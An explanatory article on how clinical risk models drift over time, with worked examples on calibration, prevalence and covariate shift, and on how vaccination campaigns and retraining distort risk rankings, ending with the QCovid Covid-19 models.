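# Distribution shift over time in clinical prediction models, and the case of vaccination targeting

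## What a clinical risk model assumes about the patients it will meet

A clinical prediction model, or risk model, is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's recorded characteristics to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a tumour being malignant, a heart attack occurring within ten years, or a bout of influenza leading to hospital admission. Doctors and health services use these probabilities to decide who gets an operation, a drug or a dose of vaccine. Developers build the model from patients whose outcomes they already know, and clinics then use it on later patients. It works to the extent that the later patients resemble the earlier ones in the respects that matter for the prediction. A failure of that resemblance is called distribution shift, or drift when it happens over time.

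Some drift has causes unrelated to the model, such as a disease becoming rarer, but using the model can also cause drift. If a clinic vaccinates the people with the highest scores, their risk falls, and their scores are then too high.

### Fitting a model and choosing a threshold

Logistic regression is the plain case. The developer takes records of past patients, each with some predictors x₁ to xₖ (age, diagnoses, test results) and an outcome that is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The formula is

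log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

where p is the probability of the event and p / (1 − p) is its odds. Fitting means searching for the weights b that make the outcomes in the records most probable. Take some made-up weights for a winter hospital admission with influenza: −6 to start, plus 0.06 for each year of age over 50, plus 1.2 for heart failure. A 75-year-old with heart failure has log-odds of −6 + 1.5 + 1.2 = −3.3, which is a risk of about 3.6%. The same person without heart failure has a risk of about 1.1%.

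The starting value b₀ sets the overall level of predicted risk, so it reflects how common the outcome was in the years and places the training records came from. Neural networks and other flexible methods replace the right-hand side of the formula with a more complicated function, but they depend on the training records in the same way.

Using a predicted probability to make a decision requires a threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10% for the more extensive operation, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. In general, a threshold t implies that the harm of a needless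 intervention is t / (1 − t) times the benefit of a needed one. This reasoning only holds if about 10% of patients with a score of 10% have a malignant tumour. If the true figure is 5%, surgeons who operate at that score are performing 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each needed one, more than twice as many as they meant to accept.

### One joint distribution, factored two ways

Write X for the predictors, Y for the outcome and P(X,Y) for how often each combination of the two occurs. The assumption behind the whole exercise is that P(X,Y) is the same in the training data and in the clinic. When the two distributions are close, as *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) puts it in a study of cancer recurrence, one can expect a similar error in both. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

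P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Each factoring separates a part that might change from a part that might stay the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of each factoring.

- Covariate shift: the mix of patients P(X) changes, while the risk for given predictor values, P(Y|X), stays the same. A model trained on younger patients meets an older population.
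- Prevalence shift (also "label shift"): the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, while the characteristics of those who have it, and of those who do not, stay the same. Two hospitals see a disease at different rates, but its symptoms look identical in both.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. A revised treatment protocol means that patients with the same recorded features now do better than they used to.

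The definitions overlap a little. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome for a patient with predictors x are

[P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

A prevalence shift changes only the second bracket, so it multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Individual risks change, but everyone's log-odds move by the same constant, so correcting b₀ repairs the model. Concept shift in general cannot be corrected with a single number. A new drug, for example, may help some patients and do nothing for others.

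Butler and colleagues think that most distribution shifts in health care are mixtures of more than one kind, and they warn that statistics alone may not reveal the cause. In their invented example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and investigators reweight the data to match the new mix of patients, without much success. The model fails because the second hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient, so the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

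### Discrimination and calibration

Two properties of a model can fail separately. The first is discrimination, or how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC, or c-statistic, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of events by the sum of the predicted risks, and a ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk. The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error on the log-odds scale, where 0 is ideal and negative values indicate overestimation. The calibration slope describes the spread of the predictions. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for the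 patients at highest risk and too low for those at lowest risk. A slope above 1 means the opposite.

A model can do well on some of these measures and poorly on another, as ADNEX did. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. When Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, the AUROC was 0.91, which is very good, and the calibration slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1. But the observed-to-expected ratio was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

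At an invented clinic, a model sorts 1,000 patients into groups with predicted risks of 2%, 10% and 30%. These predictions are exactly right in the training year. The later columns show two different changes.

| | Training year | Half as many fall ill | Lowest-risk group stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 2% | 10 ill of 500 | 5 ill of 495 | none seen |
| Predicted risk 10% | 30 ill of 300 | 15 ill of 285 | 30 ill of 300 |
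| Predicted risk 30% | 60 ill of 200 | 30 ill of 170 | 60 ill of 200 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Halving the number of cases is a prevalence shift. A clinic that treats patients at a predicted risk of 10% now treats 285 people whose real risk is about 5%. Someone tracking only the AUROC would miss this, because the model still ranks patients as well as before. Losing the low-risk patients is a covariate shift. The predicted risks are still correct, but the remaining patients are more alike and so harder to rank.

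van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves the general version. Discrimination depends only on P(X|Y), so a pure prevalence shift cannot touch it. Calibration depends on P(Y|X), so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under a pure covariate shift, provided that the new patients are of kinds that the training data included. "Perfectly" is a demanding condition. If a model is slightly wrong about the very old, and there were few of them in the training data, an ageing population will expose the error.

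The empirical support for this theory is weaker than the proof. A change in case mix should alter discrimination in prognostic models, which mostly predict from causes, but not in diagnostic models, which mostly predict from symptoms. Across 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models, van Amsterdam found that the relative change in AUROC had about eight times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of those validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration figures, so the half of the theory that concerns calibration was not tested.

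A separate review, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), concludes that calibration is usually more vulnerable than discrimination to changes of place and time. Covariate shift alone would not produce this pattern in prognostic models. The pattern suggests that the risk for patients with the same characteristics often changes, along with the mix of patients.

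A logistic formula returns a number for any input, however unlike the training data, so the person using the model gets no warning that a patient is unfamiliar. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) therefore list distributional shift first among their short-term safety issues, the ones that already affect decision support for diagnosis. They worry that a system will keep making wrong predictions with full confidence for a busy clinician who has learned to trust it. They want systems to recognise unfamiliar input and decline to predict, and buyers to ask how a system will be monitored for drift. They also point out that developers sometimes create the shift themselves by rebalancing the training data, because many algorithms learn best from equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. Without a later correction, the model over-diagnoses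 the rare condition.

### What changes over time

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to a medical journal by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives the most useful list of the causes of dataset shift. It sorts them into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Its best-known example is a hospital sepsis alert that staff switched off in April 2020. The studies behind each entry are in its supplement.

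Disease incidence can change over time. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* reports that, in English primary-care records on 1.8 million people, the rate of cardiovascular disease in 2010 was 0.61 times the 1998 rate, after adjustment for age and sex. The ratio was 0.52 for disease that general practitioners recorded and 0.94 for hospital admissions. By either measure, a model that ignores the decline will tend to overpredict risk. In England, the threshold for offering a statin is a predicted risk of 10%. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* estimates that allowing for the trend would have moved 62% of the women and 51% of the men at or above that threshold in 2016 below it.

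The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues attributes the miscalibration to the spread of statins. That may be premature, because the study it cites, *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions* (Pate, van Staa and Emsley, 2020), treated the role of statins as a question to test. The population was also changing in other ways. *Effect of secular trends on age-related trajectories of cardiovascular risk factors*, which followed British civil servants from 1985 to 2009, describes obesity getting worse while blood pressure and cholesterol improved.

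Incidence varies within a year with environment and season. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists season among the common causes of prevalence shift, and influenza is the standard example. Finlayson and colleagues cite Google Flu Trends, a service for estimating influenza in the United States, which relied too heavily on the usual winter pattern and missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic.

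People also change their behavior. After Angelina Jolie made her genetic risk of breast cancer public, more women asked for testing, so the patients arriving at clinics differed from those in older data. Hospitals respond to financial incentives. When the agency that runs Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, according to a study in the supplement, while recorded mortality among these patients fell. Presumably many milder cases were now coded as severe sepsis.

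Measurements can change even if the patients don't. More sensitive blood tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, turn positive in many conditions besides a heart attack. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care deteriorated abruptly when the hospital replaced the software that stored its data. When staff order a test can also be informative. Another study in the supplement found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more in a predictive model than the result. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) use a natural experiment in which they train a model on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and test it on those admitted at weekends, when staff order tests differently.

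The best-documented coding change is the American move from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 to ICD-10) in October 2015, which raised the number of diagnostic codes from about 14,600 to 71,500. Models usually use broader categories that software builds from these codes. In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) tracked how common those categories were each month in insurance claims for more than 18 million people between 2010 and 2017. In two of the three grouping systems, the prevalence of about one category in six rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch. The third system has only 19 very broad chapters, and none of them changed by that much.

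Recorded diagnoses in the acute heart attack category of the system that the US government uses for insurance payments rose by 131.5% because the system had begun to include another type of heart attack in that category. A rival system that already included it showed no jump. For a risk model that used this category as a predictor, the share of patients with the recorded diagnosis would have more than doubled from one month to the next. However, *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* found that the transition had minimal effects in seven of eight mental health categories.

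Finally, doctors' responses to a model's predictions can change the outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues note in their 2023 review that if doctors treat high-risk patients effectively, some predicted events never happen, and nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment. Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Challen and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative instead of curative care and die as predicted. Retraining the model on those deaths would strengthen the prediction.

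### Gradual, sudden and seasonal change

These causes act at different speeds, which affects how easily they can be noticed. The incidence of cardiovascular disease in England fell by roughly 4% a year, too little to notice in any one month but enough to reduce it by well over a third in twelve years. Record-keeping can also change gradually. In the same English data, smoking status was missing for 47% of people in 1998 and 14% in 2010.

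The coding switch was abrupt, with 99.8% of diagnoses carrying the new codes in October 2015, the month it took effect. Such a change has a definite date, and people often know about it in advance, so Finlayson and colleagues want hospital committees to flag changes in software and coding before they reach a model. Pandemics have no planned date, so committees can't flag them in the same way.

Seasonal changes reverse, so last month's data may be a worse guide to this month than data from the same month last year. Finlayson and colleagues suggest retraining models to account for the season, or using separate models at different times of year. Annual averages don't reveal the problem. A model of influenza admissions that doesn't account for the season could have an observed-to-expected ratio of 1 over twelve months while its predictions are far too low in January and far too high in July.

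## A worked example: what covering the high-risk group does to the model

This example shows how a successful vaccination campaign changes the data a risk model is applied to. In an invented population of 100,000 unvaccinated people, 10,000 have a 5% risk of severe disease over one winter, 30,000 have a 1% risk and 60,000 have a 0.1% risk. A model that assigns each person the correct risk predicts 500 + 300 + 60 = 860 cases.

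The health service uses the model to send vaccine to the high-risk group. Coverage, the share of a group that has had the vaccine, reaches 90% there and stays at zero elsewhere. Vaccine effectiveness, the proportional reduction in a person's risk, is 80%. The 9,000 vaccinated people now face a risk of 1% and have 90 cases between them. The 1,000 who missed out still face 5% and have 50 cases. That makes 140 cases among 10,000 people, an average risk of 1.4%. In general, if a group's risk without vaccine is r, its coverage is c and the effectiveness is e, its average risk is

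r × (1 − c × e)

which here is 5% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8).

| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the high-risk group | 500 | 140 |
| Cases in the middle group | 300 | 300 |
| Cases in the low-risk group | 60 | 60 |
| All cases | 860 | 500 |
| High-risk group's share of cases | 58% | 28% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.63 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.75 |

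The model has not changed, but it now predicts 72% more cases than occur. It also ranks people less well, because most cases now come from the middle group rather than from the people with the highest scores. Someone monitoring these figures might well conclude that the model is broken, but they changed because vaccination prevented 360 cases.

Correcting the intercept, the repair for a prevalence shift, would bring the predicted total down to 500 but leave the predictions for individual groups wrong. The model would predict a risk of 2.9% for the high-risk group, where the real average is 1.4%, and 0.58% for the middle group, where the real figure is 1%. The campaign is a concept shift if the model has no information on vaccination, but a covariate shift if vaccination status is a predictor, though towards a kind of patient that the training data did not contain.

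Something similar happened with Covid-19. Christie, Henley and colleagues (2021), in *Decreases in COVID-19 Cases, Emergency Department Visits, Hospital Admissions, and Deaths*, compared the United States just before the first vaccinations with late April 2021. By then, 82% of people aged 65 and over had had at least one dose, compared with 42% of those aged 18 to 49. The over-70s' share of adult Covid-19 admissions fell from 45.6% to 27.6%. Their admission rate fell from 9.6 times that of the under-50s to 3.3 times, a 65% drop in the ratio. In the invented population, the ratio between the top two groups falls by 72%, from 5 to 1.4. Nicolay, Innocenti and colleagues (2021), in *Initial assessment of the COVID-19 vaccination's impact on case numbers*, used admissions data from nine European countries to make a similar comparison between the over-80s and people aged 25 to 59. The ratio was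 78% lower where at least 80% of the over-80s had completed their vaccination than where fewer than 20% had.

Both studies compare whole age groups and have no individual vaccination records, so they cannot separate the effect of vaccination from other causes. Christie's team point out that the ratio for deaths began to fall just after the first injections, too early for vaccination to explain the whole decline.

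### Unvaccinated risk, current risk and the benefit of a dose

Whether the old model is now wrong depends on what it is supposed to predict. That could be a person's unvaccinated risk (their risk without the vaccine), their current risk (their risk given the vaccination and other protection they already have), or the benefit of a dose (how much one more dose would reduce their risk).

The table below gives all three for people in the invented population, assuming that a new dose restores effectiveness to 80% and adds nothing if effectiveness is still at that level.

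| Person | Unvaccinated risk | Current risk | Cases averted per 100 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, unvaccinated | 5% | 5% | 4 |
| High-risk, recently vaccinated | 5% | 1% | 0 |
| High-risk, protection down to 40% | 5% | 3% | 2 |
| Middle group, unvaccinated | 1% | 1% | 0.8 |

The old model still correctly predicts everyone's risk without vaccination, but it overestimates the current risk of vaccinated people, which is the only reason the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.58. The table also shows why current risk alone is a poor guide to who should get a dose. A recently vaccinated high-risk person and an unvaccinated person from the middle group both have a current risk of 1%, but only the unvaccinated person would benefit from a dose today.

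Portuguese records from the summer of 2022 contain almost exactly this pair. *COVID-19 mRNA vaccine effectiveness (second and first booster dose) against hospitalisation* reports 336 Covid-19 hospitalisations per 100,000 person-years among people aged 80 and over who had had a second booster, and 299 among unvaccinated people aged 60 to 79. The rate among unvaccinated people aged 80 and over was 1,505.

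In medicine, the gap between risk without treatment and risk under current practice can be large. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) estimated both for Dutch patients starting dialysis. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the chance of dying within ten years was about 60% if nobody received a kidney transplant and about 43% with transplants as available at the time. They argue that only the risk without treatment can inform a decision to start treatment. They give QRISK3, which estimates ten-year cardiovascular risk in England, as an example of a model that could be misread. Its developers excluded people already taking statins but ignored statins that people started later, so the predictions include some of the benefit of treatment. A doctor who reads them as untreated risk will underestimate that risk and may prescribe too little.

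Risk without vaccination is the right basis for deciding who gets a first dose, and the old model is still a good guide to it. Multiplying the model's predictions by the vaccine's 80% effectiveness gives 4 cases averted per 100 doses in the high-risk group and 0.8 in the middle group. The next 1,000 doses should therefore go to the 1,000 high-risk people whom the campaign missed, which would avert 40 cases, compared with 8 if the doses went to the middle group. These estimates assume that the vaccine works about equally well in both groups. If it were 80% effective in the middle group, its effectiveness in the high-risk group would have to fall below 16% before the middle group became the better choice.

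Estimating a booster's benefit takes more information, because the benefit depends on how much protection is left. It is the unvaccinated risk times the difference between effectiveness after the dose and effectiveness now. It also equals the current risk times the incremental effectiveness, which is the proportional reduction in risk compared with not having the extra dose. For the high-risk person whose protection has dropped to 40%, a booster cuts the current risk by two thirds, from 3% to 1%.

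The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) report *Estimating the number needed to vaccinate to prevent a COVID-19 hospitalisation* (2024) uses the second form of the calculation, starting from the monthly rate of hospital admission in each age and risk group. It assumes that an extra dose reduces the rate by 45% in each of the first two months, then by 35%, 20%, 15% and 10% over the next four. If the rate is 10 per 100,000 a month, 100,000 doses avert 17 admissions over the six months, or one for every 5,882 doses. UKHSA estimated that preventing one admission took about 14,900 doses among people aged 75 to 79 with no recorded risk condition, 1,900 among those of the same age with one, and 690 among those with a weakened immune system. It assumed the same incremental effectiveness for every group, so these differences come entirely from current risk. UKHSA's earlier *Estimation of number needed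 to vaccinate to prevent a COVID-19 hospitalisation* (2023) made separate calculations for the first course, the third dose and the seasonal boosters.

This method needs the admission rate among people who have not had the booster. If most of a group had a booster last winter, the group's overall rate for that winter already includes the booster's effect, and using that rate would make the next booster look less worthwhile than it is.

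An annual vaccine such as the one for influenza is closer to a first dose than to a booster. Each autumn the choice is whether to protect someone for the coming winter, so the useful quantity is their unvaccinated risk multiplied by the effectiveness expected that season, minus any remaining protection. Last winter's observed risk is a poor substitute because last winter's vaccinations had lowered it.

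### The retraining trap

Suppose the health service responds to the ratio of 0.58 by refitting the model on data from after the campaign, and the data do not include vaccination status. The new model predicts a risk of 1.4% for the high-risk group, 1% for the middle group and 0.1% for the rest. Its observed-to-expected ratio is 1. It is an improvement by the usual tests, but it predicts 1.4% for a high-risk person who is still unvaccinated and whose actual risk is 5%. If the service offers vaccine to everyone with a predicted risk above 2%, it will no longer offer vaccine to anyone.

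In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley, Emerson and colleagues illustrate this mistake with yearly influenza vaccination. Risk estimates in an unvaccinated population lead to widespread vaccination, the risk then appears much lower, and a model fitted to the newer data makes vaccination look no longer necessary. The first model estimates risk given a person's characteristics, while the second estimates risk given those characteristics and the actions people took in response to the first model's predictions. Replacing the first model with the second removes the vaccination that kept the risk low. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) makes the same point about risk tools in child welfare, where a model fitted to outcomes under past decisions will underestimate the baseline risk of the people whom past interventions helped.

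With 90% coverage and 80% effectiveness, the refitted model at least keeps the groups in the right order. With a better campaign it would not. Call the unvaccinated risks of the high-risk and middle groups r₁ and r₂, and suppose only the high-risk group gets vaccine. The refitted model puts the high-risk group below the middle group when

r₁ × (1 − c × e) < r₂

which rearranges to

c × e > 1 − r₂ / r₁

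Here r₂ / r₁ is one fifth, so the order reverses once coverage times effectiveness exceeds 0.8. At 80% effectiveness, even full coverage only produces a tie. At 95% coverage and 95% effectiveness, the product is 0.90, and the high-risk group's average risk is 0.49%, about half that of the middle group. Those figures are high but not absurd for a new vaccine. *Interim findings from first-dose mass COVID-19 vaccination roll-out and COVID-19 hospital admissions*, a Scottish study from early 2021, estimated that a single dose reduced admissions by 91% or 88%, depending on the vaccine, about a month after the injection.

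The closer two groups are in risk before vaccination, the less vaccine protection it takes to reverse their order. In the American data, before vaccination, Covid-19 accounted for twice as large a share of emergency visits among people aged 65 and over as among those aged 18 to 49 (a ratio of 1.99). Christie and colleagues found that by late April 2021 the order had reversed, with a ratio of 0.82. The ratio for hospital admissions stayed well above 1. By the formula, a starting ratio of 1.99 reverses once coverage times effectiveness exceeds 0.50, while a ratio of 9.6 reverses only above 0.90. The comparison is rough because many younger adults had also had a dose by then and vaccination was not the only thing that changed.

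If both groups receive the vaccine, the middle group's risk on the right-hand side also falls, by a fraction equal to that group's coverage times effectiveness. Equal coverage and effectiveness in both groups, however high, cannot reverse the order of their risks.

The best-known reversal in a fitted clinical model involved hospital treatment rather than a vaccine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that aimed to send low-risk pneumonia patients home. One of its models contained the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than of other patients. Using this rule to decide admissions would have sent home people who were safe only because they had been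 in intensive care. The team did not use its most accurate models, which were neural networks, because nobody could see what other rules of this kind they contained. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a more readable model to records of 14,199 patients, asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that early and aggressive care explains those two effects as well.

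A reversed ranking becomes dangerous when protection wanes. Suppose that, after the campaign with 95% coverage and 95% effectiveness, effectiveness falls to 40% by the following winter. The high-risk group's average risk rises to 3.1%, but the refitted model still predicts 0.49%, below the middle group's 1%. Suppose also that the service has 9,500 doses and that a new dose restores effectiveness to 95%. If the service follows the refitted model, it gives the doses to the middle group and averts about 90 cases. It would avert about 261 by giving them to the previously vaccinated high-risk people instead.

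The obvious remedy is to record vaccination status and include it as a predictor. The refitted model can then estimate a risk of 5% for unvaccinated high-risk people and 1% for vaccinated ones, and the service can look up anyone's estimated risk without vaccination. Another option is to fit the model only to unvaccinated people. Both options require data that include unvaccinated people of every kind, which statisticians call positivity. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) states that removing any treatment from a prediction likewise requires training data with at least some people who went without it.

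The unvaccinated must also resemble the vaccinated in whatever else affects their risk, after allowing for the recorded predictors, and this is often doubtful. In the Portuguese records, people aged 80 and over who had received only the original vaccine course were admitted to hospital more often than the unvaccinated, at 1,792 against 1,505 per 100,000 person-years. After adjustment, the estimated effectiveness of that course was 56%. A model fitted to the unadjusted data would have treated vaccination as a risk factor. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* explains that this can happen even in a good risk model, because its weights describe who has the outcome and were not designed to predict the effect of changing a predictor.

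Timing also matters, because someone who is unvaccinated in October, when the model makes its prediction, may get the vaccine in November. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* calls this treatment drop-in, and notes that neither starting with untreated patients nor adding treatment as a predictor accounts for it. The analyst needs to know whether and when each person was vaccinated.

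### When vaccination protects other people

The example so far assumes that each dose affects only the person who receives it. If vaccinated people also pass on less infection, everyone's risk falls. Suppose infections drop by 30% across the invented population and severe disease drops in proportion. The 500 cases remaining after the campaign become 350, and the old model's observed-to-expected ratio falls from 0.58 to 0.41.

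The old model is now wrong about unvaccinated risk too. An unvaccinated high-risk person has a risk of 3.5%, not 5%, and 100 first doses in that group avert 2.8 cases, not 4. The ranking is unchanged because everyone's risk has fallen by the same proportion. Fitting a model only to unvaccinated people no longer recovers the original 5%, because they also benefit from other people's vaccinations. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* rules out this indirect benefit by assuming that treating one person does not affect another's outcome. The 3.5% figure is right for someone deciding about a single dose this winter, but it is too low for predicting what would happen if the programme ended.

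For some vaccines the indirect effect is large. In 2006, Britain began giving infants a vaccine against seven types of pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Within four years, according to *Pneumococcal carriage in children and their household contacts*, invasive disease from those types had fallen by 98% in children under two and by 81% in people aged 65 and over. The older people had not received the infant vaccine, but they benefited because vaccinated children had stopped carrying the bacteria.

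The evidence for influenza is more mixed. A Canadian trial randomised Hutterite colonies, which are close-knit farming communities, to have their children vaccinated against either influenza or hepatitis A. *Effect of Influenza Vaccination of Children on Infection Rate in Hutterite Communities*, which combines two seasons, reports that among people who had not received a study vaccine, 2.4% caught influenza in the colonies where children received the influenza vaccine, against 5.3% in the others. However, *Herd effect from influenza vaccination in non-healthcare settings*, a systematic review, found no significant indirect effect when it pooled the randomised trials, and rated the evidence as low-level overall. It found few data on hospital admissions or deaths.

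The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the British government, is more confident about influenza vaccines. JCVI (2026) credits vaccination in schools with helping to reduce transmission to adults. But JCVI (2025) says current Covid-19 vaccines give no evident protection against passing on the virus, so it recommends protecting high-risk people directly.

Nearly all the influenza evidence comes from vaccinating children. The hypothetical campaign vaccinates 9,000 people out of 100,000, chosen for their risk of severe disease rather than for how many others they infect. A 30% fall in infection is probably too much to expect from that campaign alone. A fall that large is more plausible if a children's programme is running at the same time, but then the risk model will go wrong for a reason unrelated to how anyone used it.

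### Waning protection and new strains

The earlier campaign had 90% coverage, 80% effectiveness and no indirect protection. If effectiveness falls to 40% by the next winter and nobody receives another dose, the high-risk group will have 320 cases and the whole population 680. The original model, which the service might have discarded, then has an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.79. The refitted model, which was perfectly calibrated a year earlier, has a ratio of 1.36. All of its error is in the high-risk group, where it predicts a risk of 1.4% and the actual risk is 3.2%. Underestimating that group's risk is also more harmful than overestimating it, because it delays the next dose.

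Vaccine protection against Covid-19 wanes within months. UKHSA estimated in 2024 that the previous autumn's dose was 51% effective against a hospital stay of at least two days in weeks 2 to 4 after vaccination, 37% in weeks 10 to 14, and 14% after that, though the confidence interval for the last figure includes zero. For the autumn 2025 programme, UKHSA's *Who's eligible for the 2026 COVID-19 vaccine or autumn booster* (2026) gives an average effectiveness of 47% over the first three months. Another dose can restore protection. In *Risk reduction of hospitalisation and severe disease in vaccinated COVID-19 cases*, a study of people in Navarre, Spain, who caught the virus in early 2022, the odds of hospital admission relative to the unvaccinated were 0.06 within six months of full vaccination, 0.16 after six months, and 0.06 again after a booster.

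A new strain can produce the same numbers as waning. If the vaccine is only 40% effective against the new strain, vaccinated high-risk people again have a 3% risk, and the population again has 680 cases. If protection has waned, another dose of the same vaccine averts 2 cases per 100 people. But if the strain has changed, another dose may avert almost none, and people need a vaccine matched to the new strain. Case counts alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, so someone has to compare recently vaccinated people with those vaccinated long ago, or identify the strains.

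With pneumococcus, vaccination itself seems to have driven the change. As the types covered by the vaccine became less common, others replaced them. *Serotype Distribution and Disease Severity in Adults Hospitalized with Streptococcus pneumoniae Infection* reports that disease from the thirteen types in a later British vaccine fell substantially and then levelled off, while disease from other types increased in all age groups. In *Divergent serotype replacement trends and increasing diversity in pneumococcal disease*, Løchen, Croucher and Anderson (2020) gathered national trends from Europe, North America and Australia and found that, because of such replacement, the effect of vaccination on total invasive disease varied between countries. A risk model fitted to the years just after a vaccine was introduced could therefore underestimate later disease, even if coverage and protection stayed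 the same.

Covid-19 and influenza strains can change within a season. Britain's Covid-19 vaccines in autumn 2023 included one matched to the XBB family of variants. JCVI recounts that the more distant JN.1 family had replaced XBB by early December. In the winter of 2025–26, most influenza came from an H3N2 strain that had drifted from the one in the vaccine. JCVI reports that the vaccines still gave useful protection, but that the drift reduced their effectiveness more in adults than in children. So a new strain can change both the overall benefit of vaccination and the relative benefit of vaccinating different groups.

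Even when vaccination doesn't change, the risk to unvaccinated people varies widely from year to year. The committee's figures for deaths attributable to influenza range from 3,798 in 2025–26 to 14,378 in 2022–23. A model fitted to one of those winters would have predicted the wrong level of risk for the other.

### When the model does not go stale

Many campaigns are too weak to noticeably affect a model. Suppose reminder letters raise coverage in the high-risk group from 70% to 72%, with a vaccine that is 50% effective. The group's average risk falls from 3.25% to 3.20%, which is too small a change to notice in practice. Feedback becomes a problem only when acting on the predictions changes coverage a lot and the vaccine works well.

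A model can also remain accurate under a strong programme if its training data were collected while the programme was running. If 90% of the high-risk group were vaccinated in those years and 90% still are, a prediction of 1.4% is correct for that group's risk under the programme. Van Geloven and colleagues state that the proportion of people treated must stay similar to that in the training data in every subgroup the model distinguishes. A hospital can then use the predictions to plan its beds, but not to decide whether to continue the programme, because stopping it would break this condition.

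If coverage and effectiveness are the same in every group, vaccination reduces all risks by the same factor and does not change their ranking. Vaccinating 90% of the whole invented population, not just the high-risk group, would leave 241 cases and an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.28. That is much further from 1 than 0.58, but the AUROC stays at 0.84, and a single correction to the overall level of the predictions would remove almost all of the miscalibration.

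The remaining case is a model built from the start to predict unvaccinated risk, with vaccination dates kept separately and used to work out the benefit of the next dose. A campaign then changes a person's vaccination record without changing the relation the model describes. This works as long as infection levels and circulating strains stay roughly the same and enough people remain unvaccinated to check the predictions against. At 95% coverage, the invented high-risk group has only 500 unvaccinated people, with about 25 cases in a winter. From those numbers alone, an analyst could only narrow their risk to between about 3.4% and 7.3%.

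## Covid-19 risk models before and after vaccination

The QCovid models are a real counterpart to the invented campaign. Researchers in England built the first one before any vaccine existed, and the government used it to prioritise people for vaccination. The researchers then built new versions from the records of vaccinated people. The models ranked people well by risk throughout, but their predicted probabilities were much less reliable, and it is hard to tell how much of that was due to vaccination.

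### The original model

England's Chief Medical Officer commissioned the QCovid risk model early in the pandemic. Clift, Coupland and colleagues (2020), in *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality*, fitted it to the records of 6.08 million adults followed from 24 January 2020, when Britain reported its first cases, to 30 April. During that time, 4,384 died of Covid-19 and 10,776 were admitted to hospital with it. According to *Common protocol for validation of the QCOVID algorithm*, the model has 40 inputs, including age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index, local deprivation and 33 medical conditions and treatments.

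QCovid predicts the chance that someone will catch the virus and die of it, and the chance that they will catch it and go into hospital. Each prediction combines the risk of infection, which depends on how much virus is circulating and how many people someone meets, with the risk of severe illness once infected. Modelling the risk of severe illness alone would have required widespread testing. In spring 2020 only people ill enough to go to hospital were tested, so a model fitted to positive tests would have overestimated that risk.

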